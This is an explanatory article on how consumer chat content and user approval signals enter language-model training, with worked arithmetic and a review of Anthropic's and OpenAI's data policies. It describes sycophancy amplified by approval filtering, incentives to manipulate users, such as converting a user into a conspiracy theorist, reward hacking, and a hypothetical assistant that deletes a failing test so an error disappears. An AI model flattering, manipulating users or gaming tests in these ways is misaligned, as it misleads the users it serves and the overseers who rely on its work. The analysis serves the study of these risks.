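# Training on consumer chat content versus training on user approval as reward

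## How a conversation can enter training, and what each use rewards

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, learn from text, some of which comes from their users. If a user's settings allow it, the company may train a later model on their conversations. "Training on user conversations" covers two different practices. A company can use the content of a conversation, either the words themselves or the questions in it, which make good practice material. Or it can use the user's reaction to a reply, and train the model to produce more of whatever users react to well.

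Content use is training on the words of a conversation, whatever the user thought of the reply. A user approval signal is any sign of how the user received a reply, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, an accepted edit or a return visit. A company may collect both conversations and approval signals. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* separately lists the chats that users allow the company to use and the material that users submit through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down button.

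People worry about training on user approval because users sometimes like replies that are bad for them. Rewarding approval may therefore push a model towards sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, and perhaps towards manipulation. Training on chat content seems to avoid this pressure, but whether it does depends on who or what decides, at each point in training, which behaviour becomes more common.

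### The stages of training

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict text. In pretraining, engineers run the model on an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", where the model's first guesses are close to random and its later ones are sensible. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes the training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from September 2026, in this order. One part of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the next word in a smaller set of chosen answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*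 (2025) describes that set as ideal responses written by humans or existing models.

Reinforcement learning, the other main part, works from verdicts instead of model answers. The model writes several replies to a prompt, some judge gives each a number, the reward, and the update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Since people cannot score millions of replies by hand, companies usually train a second model, a reward model, to predict their judgements. Judges compare two replies at a time, and the reward model learns a score r for each such that

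P(first preferred to second) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

A one-point lead means the judge picks the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time. The judge is often someone the company pays to assess answers, and normally not the person who made the request. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) describes human reviewers who assess several responses to one prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

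### Copied text, borrowed tasks and corrections

Suppose that people show a chatbot their business plans and ask what it thinks. The model gives an honest assessment 80% of the time and flatters the other 20%. Users give a thumbs-up to 10% of the honest replies and 30% of the flattering ones. (The figures are invented, to make the arithmetic easy.)

The simplest thing a company can do with these chats is to copy them all into a fine-tuning set. One reply in five in that set is flattering, so a model that learns the set perfectly flatters one time in five, as before. What the model learns depends on how often each behaviour appears and which logs were included, not on anyone's rating of the replies. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats ordinary supervised fine-tuning as the special case of reward-based training in which every example gets a reward of +1 and the dataset does not depend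 on the model. Because the rewards are all equal, they don't favour any behaviour over another. Copying can still do harm, because it passes on the sycophancy already in the text, though it adds none. Logs from an older model that flattered 40% of the time would teach the new one to flatter 40% of the time.

A company can also keep users' requests and discard the replies. Each request then becomes a task source, a practice prompt for which the model writes new answers, and someone or something other than that user scores them. The scorer can be a paid rater, a reward model built from paid raters' choices, or a program that runs the code to check whether it works. Users still influence training, since the model practises more on whatever they ask about most, but the scorer's judgement determines which answers are rewarded. If raters also like flattery, the model will learn to flatter. *How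 RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces this path from raters who favour agreement, to a reward model that scores agreement highly, to a model that agrees more than it did before training.

Messages that users write after a reply are harder to classify. If a chatbot's code passes two arguments in the wrong order and the user points this out, a company can train the model to give the corrected version the first time. The user's correction is a judgement about the code that a third party can check. Users are sometimes wrong, so a company that accepts every correction without checking will teach the model their mistakes. Messages such as "Brilliant, thank you" and "stop lecturing me" contain nothing to check, and a company that turns them into a score is using them as an approval signal, even though they are written text.

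### Filtering by approval

In the next use, the company fine-tunes on chats as before but keeps only the replies that users approved with a thumbs-up. This looks like training on content but behaves differently. Researchers call the general technique rejection sampling or filtering. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes it as sampling answers from a base model, discarding those that fail a check, and running standard supervised training on the rest.

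Write x for the request and y for the reply, old(y|x) for the probability that the current model gives reply y, and P(approve|x,y) for the chance that the user approves it. By Bayes' rule, the replies that survive the filter have the distribution

new(y|x) = old(y|x) × P(approve|x,y) / P(approve|x),

where P(approve|x) is the model's overall approval rate on that request. A model that fits the filtered set perfectly will reproduce this distribution. Each reply has grown or shrunk in proportion to how often users like it.

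In the example, 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 of all replies are flattering and approved, and 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 are honest and approved. Flattering replies therefore make up 0.06/0.14, or 43%, of the filtered set. The company releases the new model, collects new chats and filters again. Each round triples the odds of a flattering reply against an honest one, because users approve flattery three times as often.

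| What goes into the training set | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Replies that users approved | 20% | 43% | 69% | 87% |
| Half user-approved replies, half reference text with 20% flattery | 20% | 31% | 39% | 43% |
| Replies approved by a rater with the opposite taste (honest 30%, flattering 10%) | 20% | 8% | 3% | 1% |

The methods in the first two rows use the same people's conversations, and a privacy notice could describe both as training on chats. The method in the last row uses the same filter as the one in the second row, but with a different judge.

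Filtering also turns out to be a form of reinforcement learning, and the proof is short. When engineers train against a reward they usually add a penalty for drifting away from the old model, because a model that chases the score alone may exploit errors in the reward model, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(new‖old), which is the average under the new model of log(new/old). Training then looks for the model that maximises

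average reward − β × KL(new‖old),

where β sets how much drift costs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the exact solution:

new(y|x) ∝ old(y|x) × exp(reward(x,y)/β).

If the reward is log P(approve|x,y) and β is 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm and leaves old(y|x) × P(approve|x,y), the filtering formula. In the example, the two rewards are log 0.30 = −1.20 and log 0.10 = −2.30. They differ by 1.10, and e to the power 1.10 is 3, which gives the same tripling of the odds. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for a whole family of accept-or-reject rules. The paper is mainly about image generators, but the lemma holds for any kind of output. A formula that Shapira and colleagues derive for the growth of an unwanted behaviour gives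 the same first step. With these numbers, the increase is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.3 − 0.1)/0.14, or 23 percentage points, from 20% to 43%.

The equivalence concerns where training ends up if it goes perfectly, so one round of filtering matches one complete run of penalised reinforcement learning, not a single small update. With limited data or a limited model, the two methods can miss the common target in different ways, because supervised training and reinforcement learning measure distance from the target in opposite directions. Still, the methods have been converging in practice. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that with simple pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, comes close to repeated supervised fine-tuning on filtered answers, except that GRPO also learns from the failures. Readers therefore learn very little from a company's statement that it uses chats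 "only for fine-tuning" unless they also know how the chats were selected.

Repeating the filter has the same effect as weakening the penalty. After t rounds with unchanging tastes, the formula multiplies the old probability by P(approve|x,y) to the power t, which is penalised reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) reach the same relation for users who pick a favourite from a set of candidates, in the limit of a very large set. They also prove that the model ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward among those it could produce at the start, and the variety among the rest disappears. In the example, this means the model flatters all the time. Mixing in other material changes the outcome. With half the training set fixed at 20% flattery, as in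 the third row of the table, the share climbs more slowly and levels off at about 46%.

### Approval as reward, and approval as a test for release

The most direct use of user approval is as the reward, or part of it, in reinforcement learning. The company might train a reward model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, then use it to score the language model's new replies by how much users would probably like them. As with the filter, behaviour that users like becomes more common. But a filter can only choose among replies that real users saw and rated, while a reward model can score any reply. Its scores may be poor for replies unlike those users have rated, which leaves room for reward hacking, where training raises the reward in a way its designers did not want. Engineers can also set how strongly the reward changes the model by adjusting β. If the reward is the plain approval rate (0.30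 or 0.10, without the logarithm), flattery rises from 20% to only 23% with β at 1, but to 65% with β at 0.1.

User approval rarely acts alone. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things it considers when choosing reward signals, and adds that their relative weighting shapes the final behaviour. The formula makes this concrete. Give equal weight to the users' log approval and to that of the rater with the opposite taste, and the tripling meets a division by three, so flattery stays at 20%. Halve the rater's weight and it rises to 30%, though no one has touched the user signal. (OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, involves a shift of balance of this kind.)

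User reactions can also enter after training, when a company chooses which model to release. In an A/B test, it gives different users different versions and compares how they respond. OpenAI describes running small tests like this before a release, with measures that include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The test doesn't change the weights of either model, but the choice between them still favours approval. In the example, a candidate that flatters 20% of the time gets a thumbs-up on 14% of its replies, and one that flatters 43% of the time gets a thumbs-up on 19%. If the company decides by thumbs ratings, it ships the second and starts the next round of training from there. This is much less precise than reinforcement learning because it compares a few finished models rather than millions of replies, and people who look at other evidence can overrule it. But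 it can let user approval influence a company's models even if every training run uses only paid raters.

### How approval gets into neutral-looking data

A dataset can reflect users' choices without containing any ratings. Ferbach and colleagues point to JourneyDB, a collection of pictures made with the image generator Midjourney. A user types a prompt, Midjourney returns four pictures, and the user asks for a larger version of a favourite. JourneyDB includes only the enlarged pictures. Although the collection looks like a plain set of prompts and images, users' preferences have already filtered it, so the arithmetic above applies to a model trained on it.

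Chat logs may have the same property if pleased users talk longer, because their conversations then fill more of the log. Suppose that 20% of chats are flattering throughout, the rest are honest throughout, and flattering chats are 1.5 times as long. If a company trains on every reply, with no filter or ratings, 27% of the replies in its training set flatter. If flattering chats are three times as long, the share is 43%, the same as the thumbs-up filter produced. These figures are inferred from the formula, not measured, and the size of the effect in a real log would depend on how chat length varies with flattery. Some pleased users surely get what they came for and leave, which would pull the other way. Giving each conversation equal weight regardless of length would remove the length effect.

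It would not remove the effect of people leaving the service. Users who dislike flattery may go elsewhere, and the log then over-represents those who enjoy it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a parallel in news recommendation, where inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and drives moderates away, and the recommender's metrics improve. The paper distinguishes this change in who the users are from a change in what a given user wants.

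### Exploiting a taste and changing a person

In the worked example, users' preferences stayed the same. They approved 30% of flattering replies throughout, while the share of the model's replies that were flattering rose from 20% to 87%. Training exploited a preference users already had. Manipulation in the fuller sense would change users' approval rates, for instance by making someone so dependent on praise that they approve 60% of flattering replies and almost no honest ones.

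An influence incentive exists wherever changing or exploiting the person who supplies the reward raises the reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a narrower formal definition that covers only change. Under this definition, an objective contains an incentive to influence if every strategy that maximises it makes the person's way of judging develop differently than it would if the system did nothing. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulates some users who already want encouragement in a harmful habit, whom a system could exploit without changing, and some who are undecided, whom it could change.

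Training can reward a model for exploiting a user's existing tastes with only one reaction to one reply. It rewards changing the user only if the reward also depends on reactions that come after the change. If training credits the first reply only with the approval of the user as they were when it arrived, changing their state of mind adds nothing to the reward. If later reactions also count, a first reply that gets less approval can still raise the total reward by changing the user so that they approve more of later replies.

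Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob rates the material −100 before he is converted and +100 afterwards. Influencing him therefore loses the system 100 over one step, breaks even over two and gains 100 over three. For any longer horizon, the best strategy is to convert him at once and keep showing him the material. The paper also proves a more general result for a simple class of cases with two possible states of mind. If the altered person gives a higher average reward than any strategy can earn from the unaltered one, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile for the system.

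Users' later reactions can enter training without anyone planning it, through a score for a whole conversation or a count of return visits. Krueger and colleagues found a less obvious route. They gave a simple learner two prediction tasks, set up so that a deliberately bad guess on one made the other easier at the next step. Learners trained in the ordinary way, only on their present error, did not learn to do this. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran several learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this loop, learners often sacrificed the first task for the second, although the measure of success had not changed. In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop made users' interests drift earlier and further. A company that repeatedly picks releases by user metrics is also running an outer loop, and if a test lasts long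 enough for a model to change its users, those changes count in the model's favour. It is uncertain how strong this selection is with a handful of candidates per release, but it is probably far weaker than in the experiment.

Limiting the horizon to a single reply does not remove the incentive to influence the user, because the user rates the reply after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. Carroll and colleagues note that a system judged in retrospect can gain reward by persuading its judge even when there is only one step. They note that the judge can be a user or a paid rater, and that the system can persuade either through flattery, an air of authority or the omission of awkward facts. Longer horizons can even help. Clickbait gets clicks but loses readers' trust, so a system rewarded over the following weeks has a reason to avoid it that a system rewarded only for the click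 lacks.

People's tastes can also change when training doesn't reward changing them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a generator that retrains on the outputs its users pick, while the users' tastes drift a little each round towards whatever it shows them. The training objective has no term that rewards this drift, but when user-picked outputs are the only training data, a kind of output with a large enough early lead takes over, and the users come to prefer it. If outside reference data makes up a large enough share of each round's training data, the generator and its users instead settle on one stable mixture, wherever they began.

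## Anthropic's 2025 change to its consumer terms

Before the autumn of 2025, Anthropic did not train its models on most consumer conversations with Claude. In the version of its *Privacy Policy* (2025) that took effect in February, the company promised not to train on users' messages or Claude's replies unless its systems had flagged the conversation for a safety review, the user had reported it (for instance with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button), or the user had explicitly opted in.

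On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced new terms that allow it to train on ordinary chats unless the user turns a setting off. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lists the Free, Pro and Max plans as affected, along with Claude Code, the company's programming tool, when people use it from an account on one of those plans. The change does not apply to commercial services, including Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education and the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software, even when they access it through Amazon or Google.

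Under the old rule, someone who had not opted in and whose chats had not been flagged for safety could contribute to training only by reporting a conversation, usually by rating a reply. Apart from chats by users who had opted in, the chats available for general training therefore tended to include a user's rating. The 2025 change made unrated chats available too. Since people rate few of the replies they read, this probably added a great deal of material for training on content. The old terms already allowed the use of approval signals.

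### Which chats, and for how long

Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training on them, and for the existing 30 days if the user refuses. heise online's *Opt-out required* (2025) reports the company's explanation that models released today began development 18 to 24 months ago. According to the company, keeping data consistent over that period makes the models' behaviour more stable and predictable. Two years of development would justify keeping chats for much longer than 30 days. It does not by itself require five years, though five years would let Anthropic use the same chats for two or three generations of models.

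The terms apply only to new or resumed chats and coding sessions. Resuming an old chat probably makes its earlier messages usable too, because Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* defines the usable data as the entire related conversation. This data includes the user's custom styles and anything collected through Claude for Chrome, the company's browser tool, but excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copies it into the chat.

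| Conversation | Training setting on | Training setting off |
|---|---|---|
| New or resumed chat | May enter training, kept for five years | Stays out, 30-day retention |
| Chat with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | May enter training, kept for up to five years | The same |
| Chat flagged for safety review | May enter training | The same |
| Older chat, never resumed | Outside the new terms | Outside the new terms |
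| Deleted chat | Stays out of future training | Stays out of future training |
| Incognito chat | Not used to improve Claude | Not used to improve Claude |

Deleting a conversation keeps it out of future training runs, but Anthropic does not promise to remove its effect from a model already trained on it.

### The deadline and the switch

Existing users had to decide by a deadline, but sources disagree about the date. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), published on the day of the announcement, and heise online both give 28 September 2025, while Anthropic's own page now gives 8 October. In Anthropic's log of policy changes, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, one entry describes the version due on 28 September, and the next moves its effective date to 8 October. The early articles were therefore right when they appeared, and Anthropic must have edited its announcement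 afterwards. The log gives no reason for the delay.

New users choose at sign-up whether to allow training on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users saw a pop-up. According to the news site TechYes, it had a large heading about updated terms and a big "Accept" button. Smaller print below the button mentioned allowing chats and coding sessions to train Anthropic's models, and the switch beside it was already set to "On". Anyone who pressed "Accept" without changing the switch agreed to training.

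TechYes expected many people to do that, some without reading anything. The University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026) notes that these users' data is kept for five years instead of 30 days. In *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), Sydney Wheeler of Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in online terms, classes the revision as a move from opt-in to opt-out consent. Wheeler adds that it brings Anthropic into line with other large AI providers, whose use of the same consent model has raised concerns about user agency.

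Anthropic's announcement presents the change as a choice, telling users that they are "always in control" of the setting and can change it at any time. It also says that taking part will improve future models' coding, analysis and reasoning, and make Anthropic's detection of harmful content more accurate. *Anthropic users face a new choice*, a TechCrunch article, says this is not the full truth, because millions of real conversations would also help the company compete with OpenAI and Google. Both motives can be genuine, because the companies compete by building better models.

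The company's description is more defensible than its critics allow. Anthropic did not treat silence as agreement, since existing users had to make a selection after the deadline to keep using Claude. But the preset made it easier to agree than to refuse. Users could agree by pressing one prominent button, but to refuse they first had to notice a smaller switch and change it. Two equal buttons with nothing preset would have collected everyone's answer just as quickly. The extent to which the consent is nominal depends on how many people never noticed the switch, and the coverage contains only guesses at that number.

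How well users' consent was obtained has little bearing on whether training gives a model an incentive to influence them. Someone who read the whole pop-up carefully would learn that chats may be used to train and improve models, but not what that training rewards. The opt-out default may be a poor way to obtain consent, but it may still make the collected chats more representative of what people ask. An opt-in log includes only volunteers, and a log of rated chats includes only people who chose to give a rating, whereas an opt-out log covers most users, including those with no strong feelings about their chats.

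### Ratings and flagged chats

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) states that the company will use material for training when a user gives feedback on it, even if that user has opted out. Anthropic also reserves the right to use feedback "however we choose". When a user rates a reply with the thumbs button, Anthropic stores the entire conversation. If a user who has opted out spends forty messages discussing a divorce, then presses thumbs-down because Claude got a date wrong, the terms allow Anthropic to train on all forty messages.

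The terms also do not limit how Anthropic can use thumbs ratings. Engineers could use a thumbs-down only to find an error, such as a wrong date, then write a correct answer and train on that. They could also use ratings to filter a fine-tuning set or to train a reward model. The phrase "however we choose" covers all of these uses. Anthropic confirms on its help page that feedback may train models, and lists analysing its services, doing research and studying user behaviour as further uses, but it does not specify a training method.

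Anthropic limits what it could reward by promising to remove the user's identity from feedback before using it and not to combine feedback with the same person's other conversations. If it keeps rated conversations separate, it cannot easily credit a reply in March with the same user's thumbs-up in April, and converting Bob was worthwhile because of such later rewards. The promises don't prevent delayed rewards within one long conversation, where an early reply may make the user more receptive to a later one. They also don't stop training from exploiting tastes that users already have, because a model can learn that people like flattery without knowing who they are. Anthropic's assurance that it does not build profiles from personal data in its training material doesn't stop this either.

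Users who avoid the thumbs buttons give no explicit ratings, but their behaviour can still show approval. The February 2025 policy let Anthropic analyse aggregated usage data "to improve user experience". That wording is broad enough to cover an A/B test comparing how often people return to two versions of Claude, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic chooses its releases that way.

The other exception to the opt-out is for conversations that Anthropic flags for safety review. Anthropic may use these to improve its detection of harmful content and to enforce its rules, which includes training models for its Safeguards team. The Consumer Terms also allow their use for safety research. The exception in the February policy covered both classifiers, which sort content into categories, and models that generate text.

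A classifier of this kind learns from labels such as "scam" or "harmless", whose accuracy does not depend on whether the user enjoyed the exchange. A fraudster may be delighted with a convincing phishing email from Claude, but the classifier is still trained to flag that conversation. Users cannot refuse this exception, which raises a serious privacy question, but it does little to train a model to please them. The phrase "safety research" is less specific and could cover other kinds of training.

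### What the wording implies about method

The announcement's Q&A came closest to explaining why chats are useful for training. meetpateltech's *Anthropic Updates Consumer Terms to Allow User Data for AI Model Training* quotes Anthropic as saying that data from real-world interactions gives insight into "which responses are most useful and accurate for users". Anthropic gave the example of a developer debugging code with an AI model, an interaction that offers "valuable signals" for similar tasks in future.

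That is more than content use in the narrow sense. Copying conversations requires no judgement of the replies, but learning which responses are most useful requires someone or something to judge them. The sentence doesn't specify the judge, which could be the user, a paid reviewer who reads the transcript, or a program.

The debugging example suggests that a response can be judged without relying on whether the user was pleased. Claude proposes a fix, the developer runs the code and pastes in an error message, and Claude's second attempt works. The transcript now contains a failed answer, proof that it failed and a better answer. An engineer can often confirm all of this by running the code again. But the same sentence would also fit a worse case. Suppose Claude makes the error message disappear by deleting the test that produced it, and the developer, who has not looked closely, says thanks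 and moves on. The response was useful by the user's account, and a company that used the thanks as its signal would be rewarding Claude for deleting the test.

Anthropic's phrase combines "accurate", which suggests outside checking, with "useful for users", which suggests approval. Heise online's paraphrase calls the data "feedback" that is crucial for improving models, which sounds more like approval than the original does. In machine learning, "signal" can mean any information that helps training, so that word does not resolve the ambiguity either. At most, the sentence shows that Anthropic expects to learn from how conversations turn out as well as from their wording, not that users' approval serves as a reward.

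Anthropic has used users' conversations to identify a fault that rewarding user approval might encourage. In a study of conversations in which people sought guidance, it found sycophantic behaviour in 9% overall and in 25% of those about relationships. It reports that the research shaped the training of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Measuring sycophancy requires a standard other than user satisfaction, because users may like sycophantic answers. Someone who asks whether their partner is to blame for a quarrel, for example, may well press thumbs-up if told that the partner is.

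In the 2025 documents, Anthropic discloses that it trains on chats, that ratings enter training by a separate route, and that it keeps both for years. The documents permit almost any training method, but they do not specify who or what scores replies, if anyone does, or how much a user's rating would count relative to other judgements. Privacy policies do not usually go into such detail, so the omission is no sign of concealment. But it means that users who consent are agreeing to several different kinds of training at once.

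### User data in the 2026 documents

Anthropic has since revised its privacy policy twice, effective 12 January and 8 July 2026, but has not changed its rule on training. In its summary of the July version, the company repeats that users can control whether their conversations are used to improve its models. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses such policies, finds that the opt-out and the exceptions for safety review and feedback remain.

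The company's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, contain less about users than its policies do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, lists the training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic used the same wording for Claude Fable 5. Consumer chats could fall under "private datasets", but the list does not mention them. The September card is more specific about paid raters, whom Anthropic engages through outside platforms for work that includes "preference selection", or choosing the best of several replies.

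Anthropic confirmed that data from user interactions helped train Claude Opus 5 in the model's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure form for the European market. It explained that chats and coding sessions may enter training if users report feedback or bugs, "via thumbs and feedback buttons", or otherwise allow it. It added that it may also use data from its own employees' work with unreleased models. Anthropic did not say how much of the user data carried a rating.

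The same form lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training material but does not specify whose preferences these were. Anthropic lists this material under both text and images but ticks only text in the section on user data, so the image part must have come from somewhere other than consumer chats. Given the work that the September card describes, paid raters are the most likely source of much of the text part too, but users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would also fit the description.

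## OpenAI's default use of ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI had been using an opt-out default for more than two years when Anthropic adopted one in 2025. In the first months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people who wanted to keep their messages out of training had to submit a form, which some found cumbersome, according to the law firm Proskauer (2023). OpenAI added a switch to ChatGPT's settings in April 2023. Roth reported in *OpenAI will let you turn off your chat history in ChatGPT* that turning it off kept new conversations out of both training and the user's saved history.

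Anyone who wanted a record of their chats therefore had a reason not to opt out of training. Users could keep their history and still opt out through OpenAI's privacy portal, though the company did little to advertise this option. In May 2024 OpenAI separated chat history from training with a new setting, "Improve the model for everyone", which lets users stop training on their chats without losing their history, as Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents* (2024) reported. By June 2024 OpenAI (2024) also offered Temporary Chat, a mode whose conversations are not used for training.

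### What the default covers

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train on content from its services for individuals, such as ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, unless the user opts out. Sharing is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. The content can include prompts, replies, images and files. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT*, it can also include information from connected apps such as Gmail and Drive.

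OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu, or from the API, unless the customer opts in. It gives some API customers free daily usage if they share their traffic, according to a separate OpenAI help page. It does not offer this incentive to individual ChatGPT users, whose conversations it trains on by default.

A user can opt out through either the switch or the privacy portal. Voice mode has its own control. Opting out affects only new conversations. OpenAI removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the user's account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. OpenAI does not train on a Temporary Chat, but if the user saves it, it becomes an ordinary chat and follows the account's settings.

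Ordinary Codex tasks follow the general setting, but training on "full environments" has a separate setting inside Codex, which neither the ChatGPT switch nor the privacy portal affects. OpenAI does not define "full environments" on its help page. In programming, an environment is usually the whole workspace in which an agent runs, including the project's files, the software it depends on and its tests.

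A Codex environment could be more useful for training than a transcript. Engineers could restore the project to its state before the user's request, have a new model attempt the same job, and score the attempt by running the tests. The request would supply the task, and the user's opinion of the result would not affect the score. But the environment would expose far more of the user's work than a chat does, perhaps including unpublished code. Someone who opts out in ChatGPT but never opens the Codex settings has not chosen whether to share that environment for training.

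### A thumbs-down after opting out

Suppose someone turned off "Improve the model for everyone" in January. In October they ask ChatGPT about their father's new heart medicine. Over 25 messages they upload his prescription, describe his drinking and ask whether two of the drugs interact. One reply gives a wrong dose, and they click thumbs-down.

OpenAI's opt-out kept the conversation out of training until the click, after which OpenAI may train on all of it, including the prescription and the drinking. The user's other chats remain excluded, and the switch still shows "off". Anthropic's terms contain much the same exception.

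There is a practical reason to use the whole chat, since a thumbs-down on a reply about a dose is hard to interpret without both the reply and the prescription. But the user wanted to report an error, and OpenAI treats that report as permission to use the family history too. It could instead hide the rating buttons from people who have opted out, or ask them when they click whether it may use the whole chat.

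The exception is also easy to miss. A copy of the help page that OpenAI dated 13 March 2026 describes the same default and opt-out but has no sentence about ratings. Someone who read only that copy would reasonably conclude that opting out kept every new conversation out of training.

The training opt-out switch covers only conversations without a rating, which are most of them. If a user rates a reply, OpenAI may train on that conversation and the rating even if the user has opted out. Opting out therefore withholds nearly all of a user's content from training but none of their ratings.

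As a larger hypothetical example, suppose that users hold 1,000 conversations and rate 2% of them, and that people who opt out submit ratings as often as everyone else.

| Conversations held by people who opt out | Available for training | Of these, rated | Rated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Half | 510 | 20 | 4% |
| Nine in ten | 118 | 20 | 17% |
| All | 20 | 20 | 100% |

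If many users opted out, OpenAI would have less chat content but just as many ratings, so rated chats would make up a larger share of its data. The shift would probably be smaller in practice, since people who care about privacy may also avoid the thumbs buttons. A larger share of rated chats would not by itself reward flattery, because that depends on how engineers use the ratings. But the general opt-out switch gives users no say in that use, and those who want to withhold their ratings have to stop clicking the buttons.

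### "Needs and preferences"

On the same help page, OpenAI says that the data "helps us better understand user needs and preferences", which allows its model to become "more efficient over time". This explanation gives a purpose for using the data but doesn't specify the training method.

The word "needs" fits using chats for their content or as a source of tasks. If many people ask about tenancy law, OpenAI can train on more legal text, or turn their questions into practice prompts and have lawyers score the answers. "Preferences" is more ambiguous. It could mean wishes that people state in the chat, such as metric units or shorter answers, or it could mean which replies people like. The second meaning would cover training a reward model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, filtering chats by approval, and choosing between models by A/B test. OpenAI did add a reward based on thumbs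 ratings to an update of GPT-4o in April 2025.

The wording therefore rules out almost nothing. OpenAI also writes that shared content makes its models more accurate, and a third party can check accuracy. But OpenAI does not indicate on the page which aim takes priority when users dislike an accurate reply, which is the case that matters for sycophancy. The sentence appears beside an assurance about removing personal information, and OpenAI probably did not have reward models in mind when it wrote it. That makes it weak evidence of the company's actual practice, though it is reasonable evidence of how much freedom the company has kept for itself.

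### Reports that the switch turned itself back on

On 9 and 10 September 2026, users on the forum Hacker News reported that they had turned the training setting off and later found it on again. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) collects their accounts. The person who started the thread had written down when they changed the setting. One user had turned it off the week before and found it on that morning, and another found it on after resubscribing and updating the app. Others, several of them in the European Union, replied that theirs had stayed off for months or years.

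OpenAI's best-known reply addressed a different complaint that circulated at the same time. The developer Edoardo Contente argued that having two opt-outs, one in the app and one in the privacy portal, made it seem as if using one might not be enough. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false" and said that the company respects the choice wherever users make it, which OpenAI's documentation supports. But his reply does not explain why the setting would change without the user touching it. An OpenAI employee wrote in the Hacker News thread that the company takes "painstaking care" over privacy, but did not explain the resets.

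There are too many reports of the setting being reset to ignore, but they are weak evidence. They come from people who chose to post, and some may have misremembered or checked a different account. If the setting sometimes fails to carry over when a subscription lapses or an app updates, that would explain why some users saw a reset and others never did. Nothing in the reports suggests that the resets were intentional. OpenAI could investigate this better than anyone else if it keeps a record of when each account's setting changed.

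If the switch did revert, OpenAI may have trained on chats from users who had opted out. Users who noticed later could not withdraw those chats, because opting out is not retroactive. That would be a serious failure of consent, but it would add little approval data because most of the extra chats would be unrated.

### Harms that need no approval reward

A dispute about credit broke out in the same week. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been doing related work and had used OpenAI's products. OpenAI said it had not looked at their data, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their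 usage" had helped improve its models.

The next day OpenAI made a firmer statement, saying it was impossible that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months had influenced the system in any way, according to Smithsonian magazine. This is compatible with its earlier statement because it covers only one person's use of one product over two months. Another mathematician, Andreas Thom, had earlier asked OpenAI whether months of ChatGPT conversations had entered its training data. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI answered in a single line, "that did not happen", and that Thom now regards the answer as too broad.

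Part of the difficulty probably comes from a privacy measure. Once OpenAI has separated a chat from its account, it cannot easily determine what a particular person contributed. Whatever happened in these cases, it need not have involved training on users' approval of replies. A model could learn a mathematical idea from the text of a chat, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on whether anyone liked the reply. The mathematicians complained that their ideas were used without credit.

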